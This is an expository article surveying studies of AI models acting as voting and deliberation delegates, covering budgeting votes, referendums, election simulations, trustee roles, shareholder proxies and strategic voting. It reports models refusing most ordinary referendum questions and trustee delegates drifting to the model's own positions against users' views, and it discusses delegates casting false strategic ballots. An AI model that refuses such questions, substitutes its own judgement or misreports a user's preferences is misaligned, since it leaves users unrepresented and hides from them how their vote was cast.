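The models predicted American votes well, since guessing between two candidates would be right 50 percent of the time. With 33 projects, a ballot naming three at random would match about 9 percent of the projects on another three-project ballot, and a single random choice would match another single choice 3 percent of the time. The models therefore seem to have predicted individuals' choices in the binding vote no better than guessing. A small neural network trained on the same characteristics did slightly better than the language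 models.

The group results were much closer. By the same kind of measure, the winners chosen by AI ballots matched the real winners 69.9 percent of the time under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, a related proportional method. The researchers report this as 31.6 percent higher than under greedy, but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes a match easier. When the researchers counted only as many winners as greedy had, the lead fell to 22.8 percent.

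Much as in the example, Majumdar and colleagues attribute the resilience to cheap and medium-priced projects, which need little support under equal shares and so tend to win regardless of who votes. When 80 percent of Aarau's voters were missing, equal shares still kept 84 percent of the winners. A good match is therefore weak evidence of good delegates, because poor ballots can produce the right winners if project costs largely decide the outcome. Delegates that voted at random would be a useful control.

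The models' choices were also less consistent across ballot formats than people's, agreeing about 71 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people. In the binding vote, however, people filled in only one kind of ballot, and the researchers derived the simpler ones from it, so the human ballots were bound to agree.

### Standing in for absent voters

The researchers also tested whether delegates could make up for low turnout. They worked with 252 Aarau voters who had completed surveys before and after the vote. They removed the ballots of those whose answers suggested low political engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions, and then let models vote for some of them. If $C_0$ is the match with the full result when these people are missing and $C_1$ the match once delegates vote for them, the recovery is

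$$R = \frac{C_1 - C_0}{1 - C_0}$$

If absences reduce the match to 80 percent and delegates raise it to 90, they have recovered half of the loss.

Under equal shares, delegates for 94 of the 126 people in the low-engagement group, about three quarters, were enough to recover up to 50 percent more than delegates for randomly chosen absentees. The corresponding figures were 40 percent for people with poor digital skills and 25 percent for those with little trust. Across all three groups, the proportional rules recovered on average 7.5 percent more than greedy, or 6.7 percent more with the same number of winners.

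These percentages describe small changes in the list of winners. The advantage over randomly chosen absentees came from an average of 0.71 additional projects under equal shares and 0.47 under greedy. The "absent" voters had all voted, so the researchers could check the delegates' work. People who don't vote may be harder to predict, and they don't fill in surveys about their favourite projects.

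### The same question in another language

In the Zurich experiment, even a persona based on a student's own survey answers left much of the ballot undetermined. A model's default leanings therefore also matter when it votes on a person's behalf.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, measured such leanings on 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine models received the official summaries in Switzerland's four national languages and had to answer yes or no. The prompts described no voter. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the German questions, which left eight models for the main analysis. Here are five of them:

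| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral's rise from 17 percent in German to 82 percent in Romansh is the most striking result, but it overstates the effect. The model refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so the 82 percent is based on about 28 answers. If every refusal counted as a no, the Romansh figure would be 48 percent, still almost three times the German figure. Llama's rise to 94 percent in Italian is more reliable evidence, because refusals were mainly a problem with Gemini, Grok and Mistral.

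GPT-5.4's consistency may come partly from memorized referendum results, which a model can repeat in any language. Its German answers matched the actual results 98 percent of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop for votes held after a model's release, but only two models, neither of them GPT-5.4, had at least eight such votes.

The models agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, but most of them agreed more with the centre on the referendums. A developer who tests a delegate's neutrality with a questionnaire could therefore miss how it votes on an actual law. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias towards the status quo rather than a party preference.

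Refusals are a separate problem for a delegate, because each one is an abstention the user didn't choose. Gemini's refusal rate in German fell from 98 to 13 percent when the prompt included the full official text.

### The candidate who almost disappeared

In South Korea's 2017 presidential election, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4 percent of the vote. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) simulated that election with 5,000 agents running on Qwen3-30B, each with a profile based on census data and a political orientation. Ahn got 0.9 percent of the simulated vote.

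| Candidate | Actual vote | Simulation | Simulation with a reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Jae-in | 41.1% | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| Hong Joon-pyo | 24.0% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | 21.4% | 0.9% | 18.8% |

This resembles strategic desertion, in which supporters of a candidate who can't win switch to one of the two leaders. South Korea elects its president by plurality, which gives voters a reason to do this. But nobody told the agents which candidate they liked best. Without a first choice to compare with the vote, the simulation can't show that any agent deserted Ahn.

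Kang explains the collapse differently for each model. With EXAONE, a Korean model, only 0.7 percent of the agents mentioned Ahn in their written reasons, and nearly all of those voted for him. Most agents apparently never considered him. With Qwen, 10.6 percent mentioned Ahn, but only 7.4 percent of those voted for him. Kang suggests that the models may have learned from texts written after the election, which treat the losers as marginal. Kang also suggests that a simple division into progressives, moderates and conservatives suits a contest between two camps.

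The numbers fit that second suggestion. About 26 percent of the agents were progressive and 48 percent moderate, and 95 percent of the moderates voted for the progressive party's candidate. All of the progressives plus 95 percent of the moderates make up 71.6 percent of the agents, almost exactly Moon's share. Most agents seem to have matched a label to a party, treating moderates as progressives, which takes no strategy.

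The reworded prompt listed Ahn first, described his promises in more detail and presented the election as a three-way race. This restored most of his support, and Kang concludes that the framing of the prompt mattered more than the model's knowledge. But a strategic voter would also return to Ahn on learning that he could win, so the few agents that considered him may still have abandoned him for strategic reasons. A better test would be to ask each agent for its favourite first and then change only the opinion polls in the prompt.

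The choice of model can also decide the winner. In a simulation of South Korea's 2025 presidential election with only the two main candidates, Qwen's agents elected the progressive Lee Jae-myung with 61 percent of the vote, while EXAONE's elected the conservative Kim Moon-soo with 58 percent. Lee won the real election by 49.4 to 41.2 percent.

### What people want and what is good for them

A model that accurately copies a person's vote may not serve that person well. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who use their own judgement about their constituents' interests. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four models act in both roles for 100 fictional Americans whose biographies GPT-4o wrote.

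In the mirroring condition, the model predicted how the person would vote on a policy. In the trustee condition, it estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for the person in each of six five-year periods. One version of the study combined these estimates as

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

and voted for the option with the higher total. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the future. Suppose a yes is worth 30 in the first period and 70 in each later one, and a no is always worth 50. With $\alpha = 1$, yes wins by 380 to 300. With $\alpha = 0.3$, no wins by 71 to 60.

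On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that gave full weight to the future moved towards the model's own default position:

| Votes that match the model's default | Mirroring | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
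| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. If a Republican handed a vote to such a trustee, the trustee would often cast it for the other side.

Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, because trustee votes on them mostly moved towards the expert view. But every model's default already matched the expert view there, so the shift could reflect either better judgement or a drift towards the default. The profiles were also invented, so no real person could say whether the trustee had served their interests.

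A language model therefore needs an explicit mandate from its user to act as a trustee. A user might reasonably ask for a trustee on a technical question such as fluoride in drinking water, but refuse one on abortion. A model that switches between the roles of trustee and delegate without telling its user would be hard to hold to account.

### Delegates in public use

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents deliberate for people. By late May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It periodically checks the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. It writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method picks the winner from the agents' rankings by comparing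 statements in pairs and electing any that beats all the others.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. The average similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the models' own views, although people who agree to an interview may also hold more varied opinions.

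Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have read what their agent wrote. Corrections mostly change the agent's notes, and therefore its future contributions, but similar errors in past deliberations remain uncorrected.

When somebody adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. Low and colleagues also report that each agent had only one ranking per deliberation. If the agents never reviewed the automatic placements, part of each ballot reflected the software's default rather than anyone's preference.

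Agents both write statements and vote on them, so Low and colleagues worried that trying to win would make agents represent their users less faithfully in what they wrote. They compared the site's method with nine others, and two judging models rated its winning statements the most representative. The statements were also vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. The comparison does not test whether agents ranked sincerely. Agents can read all the opinions before they rank, so they have some of the information they would need to manipulate the vote.

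### A proposal for shareholders

Many people own shares through funds, and the fund's managers usually vote on their behalf. Some large managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2 percent of eligible investors took part in a pilot at Vanguard, one of the biggest. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI delegate that learns from multiple-choice and open questions. It would estimate the probability $\pi_i$ that investor $i$ supports a proposal, and the fund would add these up, weighted by each investor's share $v_i$ of the fund:

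$$S = \sum_i v_i \pi_i$$

Suppose three investors hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a fund, and their delegates estimate probabilities of support of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. The weighted support is 54 percent, or 70 percent if the delegates first round each probability to a yes or a no. The proposal allows either method, and it lets the fund either split its votes in proportion or cast them all with the majority.

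These choices affect honesty as well as accuracy. If the fund splits its votes in proportion to the unrounded total, the largest investor's delegate can raise support from 54 to 74 percent by reporting 1 instead of 0.6. Rounding removes that incentive, because a report of 0.6 already counts as a full yes.

The proposal has not been tested. Fulay and colleagues suggest checking predictions against investors' votes on past proposals. They also warn that delegates may predict some groups' votes less accurately than others' and that investors may stop paying attention.

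In a more modest use, a chatbot recommends a party and the person casts the vote. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) finds that such chatbots roughly mimic existing voting advice websites but show apparent biases. A biased recommendation can still do harm, but the person can reject it before voting.

### Should a delegate vote strategically?

Suppose a delegate has its user's ranking and detects that a false ballot would get the user a better result. A delegate that mirrors its user should cast that ballot only if the user would have done so. A trustee should cast it whenever doing so serves the user. By the outcome standard, a delegate would be unfaithful if it used a false ballot to get a better result for a user who would have voted honestly.

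The main argument for the false ballot is that people may vote strategically themselves, so a delegate that never does puts its user at a disadvantage against those who do. The main practical argument against it is that it requires much more information. Under plurality, a delegate needs only the user's first choice to vote sincerely, but it also needs the rest of the ranking and a forecast of the other votes to vote strategically. If it abandons the user's first choice, C, for B when the user prefers A to B, the false ballot can make the result worse for the user. The studies of Aarau and Korea give little reason to trust a model to get the finer details of a person's ranking right.

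The argument changes when everybody has such a delegate. Suppose 100 users vote on three options by Borda count, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. Forty-five users rank the options A, B, C, another 45 rank them B, A, C, and ten rank them C, A, B. A delegate can bury the main rival to its user's first choice by ranking that rival last.

| Delegates that bury the main rival | A | B | C | Winner |
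|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 135 | 20 | A |
| One delegate of a B supporter | 144 | 135 | 21 | A |
| All delegates of B supporters | 100 | 135 | 65 | B |
| All delegates of A and B supporters | 100 | 90 | 110 | C |

A single false ballot would not change the result here, though it could decide a closer vote. If all of B's supporters have strategic delegates and A's supporters don't, B wins. If both groups have strategic delegates, C wins, even though 90 of the 100 users like it least.

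Delegates that are copies of one model will tend to vote alike, so the company that provides them in effect sets one voting policy for all of its users. If the company serves both large groups in this example, those 90 users get a better result when their delegates vote sincerely than when they bury rivals.

Widespread strategic voting can also improve the outcome. In a plurality vote, suppose 40 users rank A first, 35 rank the options B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins, although 60 users rank it last. If the delegates of C's 25 supporters all vote for B instead, B wins by 60 to 40. However, the tally then shows no support for C, so a city that used it as a record of public opinion would miss the first choice of a quarter of its residents.

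Equal shares creates a different incentive, which is to let other voters pay for a project. In the budgeting example, voter 10's delegate can leave the garden off the ballot. The garden still gets funded, as it would after one mistaken ballot, because the other four supporters can pay for it, and voter 10 keeps 10,000 francs for something else. If two delegates try this, the remaining three supporters can't afford the garden.

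A delegate that knows its user's ranking has no reason to misreport it in a majority vote between two options or under a strategy-proof matching procedure. Under other rules, sincere voting is the safer default, and the delegate should vote strategically only if the user explicitly asks. In that case, it should show the user both the true ranking and the ballot before it votes.

### What users tell their own delegates

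People can act strategically before their delegates vote. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, December 2025) presents a mathematical model in which two people each decide how much to tell their own delegate. They can withhold information but not lie.

Person $m$ wants the group to choose the number $\theta_m$. A delegate that knows nothing about its user reports the model's prior guess, $\mu$. If the user reveals a share $\alpha_m$ of the relevant information, the delegate reports on average

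$$\lambda(\alpha_m)\,\theta_m + [1-\lambda(\alpha_m)]\,\mu$$

where the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. The group's decision $\theta_T$ is the average of the two reports, and each person wants to minimise

$$(\theta_m - \theta_T)^2 + c(\alpha_m)$$

The second term is the cost of telling the delegate things, in time or lost privacy.

Chen and colleagues use the functions $\lambda(\alpha)=\alpha$ and $c(\alpha)=-\ln(1-\alpha)$ in their numerical examples. With these functions and a prior of 0, if two people both want 3, each reveals two thirds of the information, relying partly on the other's delegate to argue the case. The group then chooses 2, which is less than either wants. If one wants 3 and the other −3, each reveals eight ninths, because holding back would let the other pull the decision away. The group then chooses 0, the same as if both had stated their views directly.

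Nobody reveals everything in this model, partly because it places an infinite penalty on full disclosure. Delegates can still be worthwhile when direct participation takes a lot of effort. Someone whose views are close to the prior can get a better result through a delegate than in person, because the other delegate's report shifts towards that prior. If the prior resembles the default leanings in the trustee study, Democrats would benefit from this more often than Republicans.

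Real users can also lie. In the example where both want 3, each could claim to want 4.5, and the group would choose exactly 3. When users disagree, each has a reason to exaggerate further, as people do whenever a group averages their reports.

A user who would gain from a false ballot can get one from a delegate that always votes sincerely by giving it a false ranking. A delegate that voted strategically, and did it well, would give its user no reason to lie to it. Requiring delegates to vote sincerely therefore leaves strategic voting to the users who understand the voting rule and puts the others at a disadvantage, which complicates the case for the requirement. A strategy-proof rule would avoid this problem.
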